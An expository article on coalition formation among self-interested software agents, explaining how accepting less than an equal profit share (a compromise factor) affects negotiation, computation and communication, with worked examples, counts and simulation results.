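# Compromise in coalition formation among software agents: how accepting less than the best coalition affects computation and communication

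## The coalition formation problem and what makes it costly

In coalition formation, independent agents form groups to do work that none of them can do, or do well, alone. The agents in this literature are mostly computer programs that act for somebody, such as a firm or a buyer. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the field that covers this subject, borrowed its basic concepts from cooperative game theory. They also study the practical problem of how agents can find their groups when computing power and time are limited and they know little about each other. One proposed solution is compromise. An agent that accepts less than the best coalition, or less than the best share in it, may find partners sooner and so search and bargain less.

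*Coalition structure generation* (Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues, 2015) describes coalitions as short-lived groups that form for a purpose and dissolve once that purpose is gone. Members coordinate with each other but not with outsiders.

### A job for three firms

Suppose a regional authority wants a flood map of a river valley. It publishes a request for proposals and offers 150 to whoever delivers the map. The task has three subtasks: flying a survey drone, processing the images, and writing the report. Four firms each run a software agent that watches for such requests. Agent A's firm can fly the drone at a cost of 40. B's and C's firms can both process the images, B's at a cost of 30 and C's at 36. D's firm can write the report at a cost of 20. The authority pays only for the complete map, so no firm can earn anything alone.

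Kraus, Shehory and Taase formalized this kind of setting in *The Advantages of Compromising in Coalition Formation with Incomplete Information* (2004). They define a coalition for a task as a set of members, an allocation that gives each subtask to a member able to do it, and a list of payoffs that add up to the price of the task. An agent can belong to only one coalition and do only one subtask at a time. The net value of a coalition is the price minus the members' costs, so the coalition of A, B and D has a net value of 150 − 90 = 60. Replacing B with C lowers it to 54.

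In the standard version of the problem, a coalition structure is a partition of the agents, so every agent belongs to exactly one coalition, possibly by itself. Putting A, B and D together and leaving C alone is one such structure, and its total value of 60 is the highest available. Researchers call the search for the best structure "coalition structure generation". Aknine and Shehory, in *Coalition Formation* (2005), instead define a coalition structure as a set of coalitions that can together handle all the tasks present at a given moment. Counts of "structures evaluated" may therefore not be directly comparable across papers.

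### Whom to join and how to split

If the members of the mapping coalition divide the net value equally, A and D earn 20 each with B and 18 each with C, so they prefer B. If B instead demands 26, A and D are left with 17 each, and C becomes the better partner. A and D do better without B only if it demands more than 24.

So A has to know how each possible coalition would divide its payoff before it can rank them, while B cannot decide what share to demand until it knows which coalitions the others could form without it. *Cooperative games and multiagent systems* (Airiau, 2013) gives the same reason for treating the two problems together, which is that a rational agent will not join a coalition if a different one would give it a higher payoff.

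*Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1999) lists a third activity that interacts with these two, namely working out how the members will do their joint work. In the flood-map example this takes no effort, because each member has one obvious job. For delivery companies that pool their deliveries, it can be a serious optimisation problem. *Coalition Formation Among Bounded Rational Agents* (Sandholm and Lesser) analyses agents for which computing uses so many resources that they do better to stop at a rough plan than to find the perfect one. Such an agent may know even a single coalition's value only approximately, and only after doing the calculation.

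Game theorists have several rules for dividing a coalition's value, including the kernel, which balances the claims that any two members have on each other. Kraus and colleagues object that such rules do not give agents a procedure for finding each other and reaching an agreement, and that most of them depend on everyone knowing what every coalition is worth.

### Counting the possibilities

Each of *n* agents is either in a given coalition or out of it. That makes 2ⁿ combinations, and 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions once the empty one is gone. The number of partitions, which mathematicians call the Bell number, grows much faster. Sandholm and colleagues count it by adding one agent at a time. Write Z(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to divide *n* agents into exactly *k* coalitions. Then

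Z(*n*, *k*) = *k* · Z(*n* − 1, *k*) + Z(*n* − 1, *k* − 1).

The newcomer can join any one of *k* existing coalitions (the first term) or form a new one by itself (the second term). For four agents, this gives 1 partition with one coalition, 7 with two, 6 with three and 1 with four, for a total of 15. The larger Bell numbers below come from the entry *Bell or exponential numbers* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

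| Agents | Coalitions | Partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 1,382,958,545 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 51,724,158,235,372 |

(The two counts agree for four agents only by coincidence.) In 1999 Sandholm and colleagues put the practical limit for listing all partitions at about 15 agents. Faster hardware has raised that limit only a little, because 20 agents can be partitioned in about 37,000 times as many ways as 15.

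Good algorithms avoid listing every coalition structure. Dynamic programming works out the best way to split each coalition in two, stores the answer and reuses it. Branch-and-bound methods discard regions of the search space when even the best structure they could contain would be worse than one already found. *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fastest exact algorithms to date, ODP-IP and BOSS, combine the two ideas, and that its new method beats the state of the art on several kinds of test data. The paper still describes heuristics, which don't guarantee the quality of the result, as the only practical option when the number of agents makes the problem too hard.

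Agents have to search for a good coalition because bigger ones are not always better. Much of the older game theory assumed they were, in which case all the agents could join together. Sandholm and colleagues argue that forming a coalition has overhead, such as communication, and that a large group's joint plan may be harder to compute than the plans of several small groups. In the flood-map example, a coalition of all four agents would include an image processor with nothing to do.

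Forming coalitions is also easier in the request-for-proposals setting than the table suggests. Sixteen agents can form 65,535 coalitions, but a task with four subtasks needs no more than four members, and only 1,820 coalitions have exactly four. Kraus and colleagues rely on a cap on coalition size, which makes the number of candidates grow polynomially rather than exponentially. Limited skills reduce the number further. Of the 15 coalitions among A, B, C and D, only two can make the map without an idle member. Yet those two can divide 150 in any number of ways, which counts of coalitions or partitions don't include. Even if the agents found the right partners at once, they would still have some difficulty agreeing on how to divide the money.

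### Four kinds of cost

A mechanism can require less computation but more communication, or the reverse, so it helps to measure the two separately. The number of coalitions or coalition structures that agents evaluate measures computation independently of the machine. The number of messages measures communication, but a message may carry one proposal or hundreds, so Aknine and Shehory also recorded how many coalition structures the messages contained. Users notice running time, but measurements of it become outdated as hardware improves. Aknine and Shehory's figures in milliseconds come from a Windows 98 computer with 256 MB of memory.

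The remaining cost comes from rounds of negotiation. In the protocol that Kraus and colleagues use, the price of an unassigned task drops after every round, so delay leaves the agents a smaller payment to divide. The profits reported in their experiments reflect this loss.

Coalition formation can require heavy computation even when it requires little communication. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The Communication Complexity of Coalition Formation among Autonomous Agents*, studied how much agents must communicate to arrive at a division of the payoff when each knows only its own resources and preferences. For several standard rules, including the Shapley value (which pays members according to their average contribution), the necessary communication grows only in proportion to the number of agents. The computation can be far heavier. For example, every agent might report what it knows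 to one agent, which must then do an enormous calculation. A claim that compromise makes coalition formation easier therefore has to specify whether it reduces computation or communication.

That arrangement also needs agents that are willing to report honestly, which agents working for competing firms may not be.

### Why agreement is hard to reach

In the setting of Kraus and colleagues, every agent knows the price of the task and which agents can do which subtasks. Each agent knows its own costs but can only estimate the others'. Since no agent knows the true net value of a coalition, the members can only agree on how to divide the gross payment.

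Small estimation errors are enough to block a profitable coalition. Suppose A estimates B's cost at 24 when it is really 30, and is right about D. A then calculates a net value of 66 and an equal share of 22, so it offers B 46, the estimated cost plus that share. B knows its own cost and has estimated the others correctly, so it expects a payment of 50, which would give it a profit of 20. A's offer would leave it only 16. If B insists on its estimated equal share, it refuses, even though the coalition would be profitable for all three and A meant to be fair.

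Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making in Repeated Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, point out that most coalition formation models assume the value of each coalition is known, although agents often do not know even how capable their potential partners are. Shehory judged the mechanisms of the preceding decade usually inadequate for practical use because of their high computational complexity and unrealistic assumptions about the available information.

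Self-interest makes the information problem worse. B could tell A that its cost is 30, but it could also say 36, and A has no way to check. Any member can also veto a proposed coalition. If one owner ran all four agents, it could order B to accept 46 and settle accounts later. The agents in *Utility-based multiagent coalition formation with incomplete information and time constraints* (Soh and Tsatsoulis, 2003) are fully cooperative, but they still form coalitions that fall short of the best because they know too little about a changing world and must respond to events in time.

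The self-interested agents are under time pressure for two reasons. First, the price paid for the task falls each round, by 1% in the simulations by Kraus and colleagues. For the flood map, the price falls by 1.5 in the first round. The coalition's costs do not fall with it, so its profit of 60 shrinks by 2.5%. Second, the task goes to the first competent coalition that applies for it. In the example, this competition matters more than the falling price. Delay costs B about 0.5 a round, so B could hold out for about eight rounds before losing the 4 it hoped to gain. But A may turn to C in the next round, and then B gets nothing.

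### What there is to give up

B can give up part of its profit share. If it accepts the 46, it makes a profit of 16, four fifths of the 20 it thought fair. Kraus and colleagues call this fraction the compromise factor, α. An agent with α = 1 demands its whole estimated equal share, and a lower α means a larger compromise. The group's net value is still 60, and A and D receive the 4 that B gives up.

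An agent can also compromise by giving up its preferred coalition. A would rather work with B and earn 20, but if B keeps refusing, A can work with C and earn 18. Aknine and Shehory's agents compromise in this way over entire coalition structures. Each agent ranks the structures it finds acceptable and moves step by step towards ones it likes less, but it never accepts less than it would keep if the negotiation failed. The agents don't need a common currency because each one only has to rank its options.

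Finally, a designer can give up the optimal partition, as Sandholm and colleagues do when they stop a search early and accept a partition whose value is within a guaranteed bound of the best. This need not be a compromise for the agents themselves. If the search ends on the coalition of A, C and D, total profit is 54 instead of 60, but C earns 18, whereas it would be idle in the optimal partition.

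Evidence about one of these kinds of compromise does not carry over to the others. A designer who stops a search early saves computation almost by definition. But whether a self-interested agent benefits from demanding less than its share has to be tested, because its partners might keep the difference.

Aknine and Shehory argue that in some domains compromise is necessary both to get coalitions formed and to reduce the complexity of forming them. The reasoning is that an agent that demands less finds more proposals acceptable, so early proposals succeed more often and negotiation ends after fewer rounds. Agents that have found a coalition stop sending messages and evaluating alternatives, so the system as a whole communicates and computes less.

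In the procedure of Kraus and colleagues, an agent works out and ranks its possible coalitions before it makes its first proposal. Accepting less than the best coalition can spare the agent from repeating this work in later rounds, but it doesn't shorten the first ranking. The amount of effort that compromise avoids therefore depends on how much of the total comes after the first proposal.

### The main papers

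Rahwan and colleagues trace the algorithmic study of the problem to work in the 1990s by Shehory and Kraus, by Ketchpel, and by Zlotkin and Rosenschein. Tuomas Sandholm, Kate Larson, Martin Andersson, Onn Shehory and Fernando Tohmé published their work on partial search as a 1998 conference paper, *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, and as a longer journal article in 1999. *Coalition formation with uncertain heterogeneous information* (2003), by Sarit Kraus, Shehory and Gilad Taase, addressed private costs and limited time and introduced their negotiation protocol. They added compromise in 2004, and Samir Aknine and Shehory built on that result in 2005. Aknine and Shehory's reference list misprints Taase's name as "Tasse". Aknine has since returned to the search for the best partition in *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure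 Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025), which Sandholm co-authored, and again in 2026.

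## How agents negotiate coalitions without knowing each other's costs

The mechanism that Kraus and colleagues published in 2003 has a protocol, which governs when agents may make and accept proposals, and simple rules that each agent uses to choose its partners. A central manager enforces the protocol but can't enforce the rules for choosing partners, because those run inside each agent. The 2004 work on compromise keeps the same protocol, so the protocol also determines where compromise can reduce computation or communication.

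### The protocol step by step

The manager auctions the tasks and passes messages between the negotiating agents. Kraus and colleagues assume that it treats all agents alike and does not reveal their private information.

Before the first round, the manager announces the price of every task and the discount rate δ, the fraction of its price that an unassigned task loses in each round (0.01 in the simulations). The discounted price in round *r* must be P·(1 − δ)^r, where P is the announced price and the first round is round 0. The 2004 paper prints it as P·δ^r, but the simulations cannot have used that formula, because with δ = 0.01 the price of the map would drop from 150 to 1.50 in one round, far below the 90 it costs to make.

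Each round of the auction contains one round of negotiation. The manager puts the agents in a random order, and each agent gets one turn, in which it can either accept a proposal it has received or propose a coalition to all the members it wants. Proposals last for only one round. An agent that has made a proposal must wait for all the answers and cannot accept another agent's proposal in the meantime.

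A coalition can apply for a task only after every member has accepted, and applying binds the members to the task. The manager gives each task to the first qualified coalition that applies, and picks at random if several apply at once. The members of the winning coalition leave the negotiation, and the other agents continue at the lower price. The auction ends when no tasks or no agents remain, or when the prices of the remaining tasks have fallen to zero. The manager pays a coalition only after it has finished the whole task. All proposals go through the manager, so it can detect and penalise agents that make side deals.

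Each agent has only one turn per round, so 16 agents make at most 16 proposals. With four subtasks per task, each proposal goes to three other agents, which makes at most 48 proposal messages and 48 replies per round. The total amount of communication therefore depends mainly on the number of rounds.

### When to accept

An agent compares the best proposal it has received with the coalition it ranks highest. In the 2004 version, it accepts the proposal only if it would earn at least as much from it. In the 2003 version, it accepts slightly less than its preferred coalition would pay now, because if it turns the proposal down, it can form that coalition only in a later round, when the price is lower. This is a small compromise, no larger than what the agent would lose by waiting. The compromise factor, introduced a year later, lets an agent accept even less.

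In the flood-map example, suppose the manager divides the profit equally and A estimates B's cost at 37 when it is actually 30. A then expects to earn 17.67 in a coalition with B and D, and 18 in a coalition with C and D. But if A holds out for C until the next round, it expects only 17.50. A will therefore accept a proposal that includes B, even though it would rather work with C.

Whether A ever receives that proposal depends on the order of turns. If the order is D, A, B, C, then D proposes the coalition of A, B and D, the other two accept, and the task is assigned at the full price. If the order is A, C, D, B, then A proposes a coalition with C and D, and C accepts. D has estimated everybody's costs correctly and expects 18 from this proposal but 19.50 from a coalition with A and B one round later, so it refuses and proposes that coalition instead. B accepts, but A cannot, because it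 is still waiting for answers to its first proposal. Both coalitions fail, and the price drops to 148.5. A's estimate is equally wrong under both orders, but the agents lose a round because of it only under the second.

### Choosing partners

Kraus and colleagues tested two rules for ranking coalitions. One of them, the "marginal" rule, ranks coalitions by estimated net value, so if A's estimates are correct, the coalition with B and D ranks first.

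An agent that wants the largest share should compare coalitions by net value per member. Split equally, a net value of 60 gives each of three members 20, while 64 gives each of four members only 16. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies agents built on large language models and bases their preferences on value per member. In the simulations by Kraus and colleagues, total net value and net value per member rank coalitions the same way, because all the tasks in a given setting have the same number of subtasks and every member does exactly one.

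Under the "expert" rule, an agent instead ranks coalitions higher if it is an expert in them, meaning that it can do subtasks that few or none of the other members can do. Suppose D can also join two firms, F and G, to produce a brochure with an estimated net value of 66. The brochure needs text, photographs and layout, and D would write the text. F and G can also write, whereas neither A nor B can write the report for the flood map. D chooses the brochure under the marginal rule but the flood map under the expert rule.

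The expert rule worked better when agents did not know each other's costs, and the marginal rule worked better when they did. Kraus and colleagues attribute the expert rule's advantage to its ability to resolve conflicts. The design of the simulations suggests another reason. An agent with incomplete information knows only the average cost of each subtask, which is the same for every agent that can do it. If A knows only that processing images costs 33 on average, it cannot distinguish B from C by cost. The marginal rule can still help A choose between tasks, but for a given task and a given role in it, all the possible coalitions appear to have the same net value. Agents that break such ties in different ways will send each other conflicting proposals. The expert rule can break many of these ties, because all the agents know which subtasks each of them can do.

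With complete information, the conflict largely goes away. All the agents calculate the same net value for a given coalition, so the most valuable coalition ranks first for every member, and the first member to have a turn can propose it successfully. This does not always give the best overall result. Manisterski, David and colleagues (2006), in *Forming Efficient Agent Groups for Completing Complex Tasks*, describe a case where either of two agents can do a subtask of one task, but only one can do a subtask of another. If that agent is assigned to the first task, no agent is left for the second task's subtask.

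### Learning from a refusal

In the losing order of turns above, A will make the same proposal next time unless it learns from D's refusal. It could do so by revising its estimates. D would be unlikely to turn down 18 unless it expected more elsewhere, so B's cost is probably lower than A thought. If A lowers its estimate of that cost from 37 to 35, the coalition with B rises to the top of its ranking.

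A can also keep its estimates unchanged and lower its rating of the coalition that just failed. It then proposes the next coalition on its list, the one with B and D. This takes less calculation but can mislead A, since an agent under this protocol may reject a proposal simply because it is waiting for answers to its own. A would then give up on a coalition that would have formed one round later.

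Agents do something similar in ACCORD, a later auction protocol described in Scully and Madden's *Promoting Cooperation and Fairness in Self-interested Multi-Agent Systems* (2016). In the version that keeps prices private, each agent maintains a table of what it expects every other agent to charge for each subtask, and improves it through repeated dealings. It also tracks how readily others cooperate, so that it can avoid those that constantly refuse.

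Kraus and colleagues also included strategies with adaptation in their 2004 comparison. Adaptation made almost no difference to average demand, a measure of how far members of a coalition could press each other for a larger share. With incomplete information and equal division, average demand was 4.34 without adaptation and 4.46 with it.

### What the ranking costs

An agent must list the possible coalitions before it can rank them. With *n* agents and *m* tasks of *k* subtasks each, the agent could take any of *mk* subtasks, and for each one there are at most about *n*^k ways to choose who does the whole task. This gives an upper bound of about *mk* · *n*^k coalitions. The bound is too high because the agent already fills one place and no agent can fill two. For 16 agents and four tasks of four subtasks, the formula gives 1,048,576 coalitions, while the exact number is 43,680.

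Agents' limited skills reduce the number of possible coalitions much further. In the simulations, an agent has a 0.4 probability of being able to do a "regular" subtask and a 0.15 probability of being able to do a "specialized" one. If each task has two subtasks of each kind, only about 157 of the 43,680 candidate coalitions are possible on average.

If *k* has a fixed upper limit, *n*^k is a polynomial in the number of agents. With four subtasks per task, doubling the number of agents makes the list about 16 times as long. Without a limit, *k* can grow with *n*, and the list grows exponentially. Kraus and colleagues consider a cap realistic for requests for proposals and many other markets. The cap limits the list before any agent compromises, so an agent that demands its full share starts from the same list as one that will settle for 80% of it.

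Capping coalition size helps more when there are more agents. Six agents can form 63 coalitions, and a cap of four members removes few of them, leaving 56. With 60 agents, the same cap leaves 523,685 coalitions out of more than 10¹⁸.

Polynomial growth can still require a lot of computation. Going from 16 agents to 80 makes *n*⁴ 625 times as large. Adding subtasks increases the computation even more. With 15 possible partners, an agent that has chosen its own subtask can fill the other places in 2,730 ways if the task has four subtasks, and in 32,432,400 ways if it has eight. Manisterski and colleagues accordingly criticise the protocol for not scaling to large numbers of subtasks and agents. In 2004 Shehory presented two separate mechanisms, one that could handle thousands of agents and another that could handle private, inaccurate estimates of what coalitions are worth.

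Agents also repeat each other's work, since all four members of a possible coalition may calculate its value. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) describes how agents can avoid this by dividing up the calculations without exchanging messages, so that one member of each coalition calculates its value. This works because the agents in its model all assign the same value to a given coalition, but agents with private costs do not. A's estimate for the coalition of A, B and D uses A's true cost and a guess about B's, while B's estimate uses B's true cost and a guess about A's, so neither can simply adopt the other's result.

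### The simulations

Kraus and colleagues used the following six settings in their simulations. The last column shows how many candidates one agent would have to consider if every agent had every skill.

| Agents | Tasks | Subtasks per task | Most tasks the agents can complete | Candidates per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 120 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 30,240 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 75,600 |
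| 12 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 11,880 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 43,680 |
| 16 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 54,600 |

The 2003 study also included larger runs with 60 and 80 agents. For each of the six settings, the researchers generated up to 1,500 random configurations of skills, costs and prices. Half of the subtasks in each configuration were regular and half specialized. At the odds given above, more than a third of the specialized subtasks in the six-agent setting have no agent that can do them. This doesn't distort the results much, because the benchmark cannot include those tasks either.

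Each subtask has an average cost between 1 and 99. Each agent's actual cost for it comes from a normal distribution around that average with a standard deviation of 2. The price of a task is 1.5 times the sum of its subtasks' average costs, so the typical profit is half of the cost, or a third of the price.

The agents' uncertainty is quite small with these numbers. A typical subtask costs 50 and brings in a profit of 25, while an estimate of another agent's cost is usually off by about 2. Knowing the true costs therefore saves an agent little when it chooses partners. Choosing the cheaper of two agents saves about 1.1 on average compared with a random choice, and choosing the cheapest of five saves about 2.3. Yet both ranking rules did significantly better with complete information, and the marginal rule gained much more than the expert rule. Most of that gain probably came from agents agreeing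 on the same coalitions, since choosing cheaper partners could save so little.

The low discount rate also makes delay seem less harmful than it is. On a typical task, the first 1% fall in the price reduces the profit by 3%. After ten rounds, 71% of the original profit remains, and after 41 rounds none does. A higher discount rate would increase the loss from slow agreement. A wider spread of costs would make estimates less accurate, but it would also make finding the cheapest partners more valuable, so its overall effect is harder to predict.

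### How close to optimal

In the abstract of their 2003 paper, Kraus and colleagues describe the agents' overall payoff as "very close" to an experimentally measured optimum. Manisterski and colleagues, citing both the 2003 and 2004 papers, credit the protocol with 80% efficiency. That is a respectable result for simple rules, but "very close" is a generous description of losing a fifth of the available profit. The description suits complete information better than private costs, the case for which Kraus and colleagues designed the mechanism. A year later they raised profits significantly in that case by having agents compromise, so the original strategies must have missed a fair amount of the available profit.

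The benchmark called "optimal" may also fall short of the true optimum. Kraus and colleagues considered the true optimum too hard to compute, so they estimated it by hill-climbing, which improves a solution step by step and can get stuck before it reaches the best one. If hill-climbing found 95% of the true optimum, a score of 80% against the benchmark would be 76% of the true optimum.

Manisterski and colleagues showed two years later that this substitute was unnecessary for such small numbers of tasks. Their algorithm goes through every set of tasks and uses a standard matching method to find the cheapest assignment of agents to subtasks for each set in polynomial time. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of tasks, but five tasks have only 31 non-empty sets. A controller with all the costs could have computed the exact optimum for any of the six settings.

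A single score for profit also combines losses from slow negotiation with losses from choosing worse coalitions. If the benchmark counts tasks at their full price, agents would score about 80% whether they found the right coalitions but took seven extra rounds, or agreed immediately on coalitions worth a fifth less. Compromise can reduce the first kind of loss because it shortens the negotiation. To reduce the second, agents would need better information or a better ranking rule.

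### Dividing the profit when costs are private

In the 2003 study, the manager divides the profit equally among the members of a coalition. To do this it has to learn their costs, and an agent may gain by misreporting its own. If the manager relies on reported costs and B claims 35 instead of 30, B still looks cheaper than C. The manager calculates a net value of 55 and pays B its claimed cost plus a third of the net value, or 53.33. B's true profit rises from 20 to 23.33, while A's and D's profits fall from 20 to 18.33 each.

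Sometimes an agent gains by understating its cost. In an example by Manisterski and colleagues, a task pays 500 and has two subtasks. The cheapest agents can do them for 5 each, while a third agent would need 30 for the first subtask. If the third agent reports a cost of 4, it wins that subtask. Under equal division it receives 249.50, a profit of 219.50 after its true cost of 30. If it had reported honestly, it would have earned nothing from this task.

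Manisterski and colleagues prove that no protocol can guarantee the most valuable allocation if it must also pay out exactly the price of each task and leave no agent worse off, on average, for taking part. This holds even for one task with two subtasks. The proof builds on a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item. Some deals that would benefit both must fail, because each side has a reason to misstate its value. Similarly, two agents that each have a cost of 45 could profitably share a task that pays 100, but if each claims a cost of 52 in the hope of a larger payment, the task appears to lose money and nobody does it.

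If the manager can check costs, for example from receipts, equal division works for a single task. With several tasks, an agent may still hide a skill to avoid being assigned a badly paid task. The theorem limits what any mechanism could achieve with agents that misreport their costs. It cannot explain the shortfall in the simulations by Kraus and colleagues, because their agents did not misreport costs.

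Competition can discourage agents from exaggerating their costs. In the ACCORD auctions of Scully and Madden, coalitions set their own prices and the cheapest one wins. The simulated markets had 20 agents, tasks of eight subtasks, and costs with a standard deviation of 2. Some agents added between 1 and 4 units to what they asked for each subtask. They earned less than honest agents, and the more they added, the less they earned. The penalty was larger when agents had to publish their prices than when they could keep them private. With private prices, earnings also took longer to settle, because agents had more to learn about each other. These results depend on competition over price. When the price of a task is fixed, as in the flood-map example, a coalition cannot lose to a cheaper one, so exaggeration hurts an agent only if it leads potential partners to refuse that agent or choose another.

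In 2004 Kraus and colleagues called the manager's equal division too naive for self-interested agents and noted that it required a lot of effort from the manager. They had the agents negotiate the division themselves. A proposal specifies how much of the price each member will receive, and the manager pays what the members have agreed without needing to know anyone's costs.

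## Asking for less than an equal share of the profit

When agents divide the payment themselves, a small estimation error can prevent a profitable coalition from forming, as when A offered B 46 and B expected 50. How often this happens depends on the rule for splitting the profit and on how much of its share each agent demands.

### Equal and proportional splits

In the equal split that Kraus and colleagues propose, the proposer first estimates the coalition's net value, N′, at the current price of the task. If the coalition has |C| members, the proposer offers member *j* a payment of

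b′ⱼ + N′/|C|,

where b′ⱼ is the estimated cost of that member's subtask. Every member gets its estimated cost back, plus the same estimated profit.

In an invented example, agents X, Y and Z can together do a task that pays 180. The average costs of their subtasks, which all three agents know, are 20, 40 and 60. The price is therefore 1.5 times the total average cost, as in the study's simulations. The estimated net value is 180 − 120 = 60, so each agent should earn 20. X is paid 40, Y 60 and Z 80.

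The proportional split gives more profit to members with higher costs. The payment is

b′ⱼ + N′ · b′ⱼ/B′,

where B′ is the sum of the members' estimated costs. In effect, every member earns the same percentage on top of its cost, which is 50% in the example. X gets 30, Y gets 60 and Z gets 90, for profits of 10, 20 and 30. The argument for this split is that a member with higher costs invests more in the task and sometimes takes a greater risk. Its drawback is that it can reward inefficiency. In the flood-map example, B would earn 20 for processing the images. C needs 36 for the same work instead of 30, and it would earn 20.25 in B's place.

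The equal split doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't account for how hard each member is to replace. B and D earn the same, even though C could replace B and only D can write the flood-map report. Kraus and colleagues also tested a split based on the kernel, which accounts for the members' alternatives but requires estimates for coalitions that nobody has proposed.

### What the compromise factor changes

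An agent with compromise factor α accepts any payment of at least

b + α · N′/|C|,

where b is its own true cost, which it also uses to calculate N′. The idea comes from human behaviour, since people sometimes give up part of a profit they think they deserve if they expect to benefit from doing so. Compromising costs an agent only one extra multiplication, and it works with the proportional and kernel splits too.

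The factor also affects the proposals an agent makes. The agent keeps only the fraction α of its equal share, and the remaining (1 − α) · N′/|C| goes to the other members. If Y proposes the coalition with α = 0.8, it keeps a profit of 16 instead of 20. Dividing the other 4 equally between X and Z raises X's payment to 42 and Z's to 82.

An agent gives up less by accepting proposals than by making them. When it answers a proposal, α only sets the minimum it will accept, so an agent that would settle for 16 still earns 20 if the proposer offers 20. It gives up the full 20% only when it is the proposer. If one agent uses α = 0.8 in a coalition of four, and each member is equally likely to have proposed the coalition, that agent gives up an average of 5% of its share. It earns more overall if compromising gets it into about 5% more coalitions.

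An agent can ask for a smaller share only if the members can divide the profit freely. In a hedonic game, agents only have preferences about their partners, and Airiau points out that nobody can compensate an agent for missing its favourite coalition. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* models coalition formation as a hedonic game, so its agents could compromise only by joining a coalition they like less.

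### Refusals that nobody intends

Suppose X's true cost is 22 instead of the average 20. Y and Z don't know this, so they still offer X 40, which would leave it a profit of 18. X uses its true cost to calculate a net value of 58 and an equal share of 19.33. With α = 1, X refuses the offer because 18 is less than 19.33.

Both sides want an equal split, but Y and Z don't know about X's extra cost of 2, so their offer leaves X to bear all of it. If the three agents split the true profit equally, each would bear 0.67 of that cost. X turns down the offered profit of 18 because it is less than an equal share of the true profit, though only by 1.33.

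If X proposed the coalition instead, it would offer Y and Z a profit of 19.33 each. If their costs are exactly average, they expect 20, so they would refuse as well. Waiting doesn't help either. One round later the price is 178.20, and an offer from Y would give X a profit of 17.40, while X now expects 18.73, so the difference is still 1.33. Unless the agents revise their estimates or start to compromise, this coalition will never form, even though each of them would have earned at least 18 from it at the original price.

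If the proposer overestimates X's cost, X accepts the offer. For example, if X's true cost is 18, the offer of 40 gives it a profit of 22, which is more than the 20.67 it expects. So with α = 1 and a proposer whose own cost is average, an agent accepts if its cost is average or lower and refuses if its cost is higher. In the simulations, about half of all agents have above-average costs, so the chance that all the other members accept is about one in four in a coalition of three, one in eight in a coalition of four, and one in sixteen in a coalition of five.

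At α = 1, an agent refuses a proposal over any extra cost, whether 0.10 or 5, so even the small errors in the simulations can block a large share of proposals.

With α = 0.8, X demands a profit of only 15.47, so it accepts the offer that gives it 18. More generally, an agent whose cost is *d* above average accepts an equal-split offer as long as

*d* ≤ (1 − α) · N′/(|C| − α),

where N′ is the net value at average costs. In the example, the limit is 5.45, so X would accept at any cost up to 25.45. If costs have a standard deviation of 2, as in the simulations, only about 3 agents in 1,000 are further above the average than that.

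The same error causes more trouble under the proportional split. Y would offer X a payment of 30, which gives X a profit of 8. X would expect a profit of 10.46, because a higher cost also entitles it to a larger part of the profit. Even with α = 0.8, X would demand a profit of 8.37 and refuse the offer. Kraus and colleagues expected the equal split to match the agents' expectations better, and in their simulations the equal split with α = 0.8 earned slightly more in total than the proportional split.

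Agents could also avoid these refusals by telling each other more. *Coalition Formation with Limited Information Sharing for Local Energy Management* (2026) describes agents that can choose how much to reveal. In the least demanding version, they share only the net amount of energy they plan to trade with the grid. They use this to calculate a bound instead of solving the whole joint problem with full information about everyone. Sharing more tightens the bound and improves the final coalitions.

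If X told Y that its cost was 22, Y could offer it 41.33, and X would accept without any compromise. But X could gain by exaggerating its cost, just as B could when the manager divided the profit. Compromise doesn't require X to reveal its cost or Y to believe what X reports.

### When agents know each other's costs

With complete information, X, Y and Z all calculate a net value of 58. Whoever proposes the coalition offers each agent a profit of 19.33, which is what each expects. Agents no longer refuse offers because of mistaken estimates, so there is less need for compromise.

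An agent may still refuse a coalition because it prefers a different one, but a lower α makes this less likely. The tasks in the simulations vary considerably in value. With four tasks of four subtasks each, the most profitable task brings in about 32 per member on average and the next one about 27. An agent that hopes for 32 turns down 27 if α = 1, but accepts it if α = 0.8, because it then demands only about 26.

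Waiting one round reduces the profit on a typical task by about 3%, while the second-best task in this example is worth about 16% less than the best. So the agent should take the 27 only if it would otherwise have to wait several rounds or is likely to lose the better task to another coalition. Compromise makes much more sense when mistaken estimates are the problem, since X gives up 1.33 to join a coalition that could not have formed otherwise.

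### One compromising agent among many

Kraus and colleagues first tested whether an agent benefits from compromising when no other agent does. All the agents but one used α = 1, and the other used a value between 0 and 1.02. The researchers averaged 1,500 runs and divided that agent's profit by the average profit of the others. The agents used the expert rule with incomplete information and the marginal rule with complete information, which were the ranking rules that had worked better in those cases before.

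The compromising agent did best at α = 0.8 with incomplete information. With complete information it did best at 0.9, though the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 was not significant. The gain was larger with incomplete information, as expected from the arithmetic above. The published graph's scale ends at 1.5, so the compromising agent earned at most 50% more than the others.

A ratio like this could also rise because the other agents earned less. Kraus and colleagues mention another experiment in which an agent significantly increased its own profit by switching from α = 1 to α = 0.8 (p < 0.001), but they don't show the data.

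An agent can gain by demanding less even when its partners still demand everything. The table below shows roughly why, by giving the chance that all the other members accept a proposal, depending on who compromises. The calculation assumes that subtasks cost 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and that the price is 1.5 times the total cost. It also assumes that the proposer has an average cost and divides whatever it gives up equally, and that nobody knows of a better task.

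| Who uses α = 0.8 | 3 members | 4 members | 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| One of the agents that answer | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| Only the proposer | 94% | 65% | 38% |
| Everyone | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

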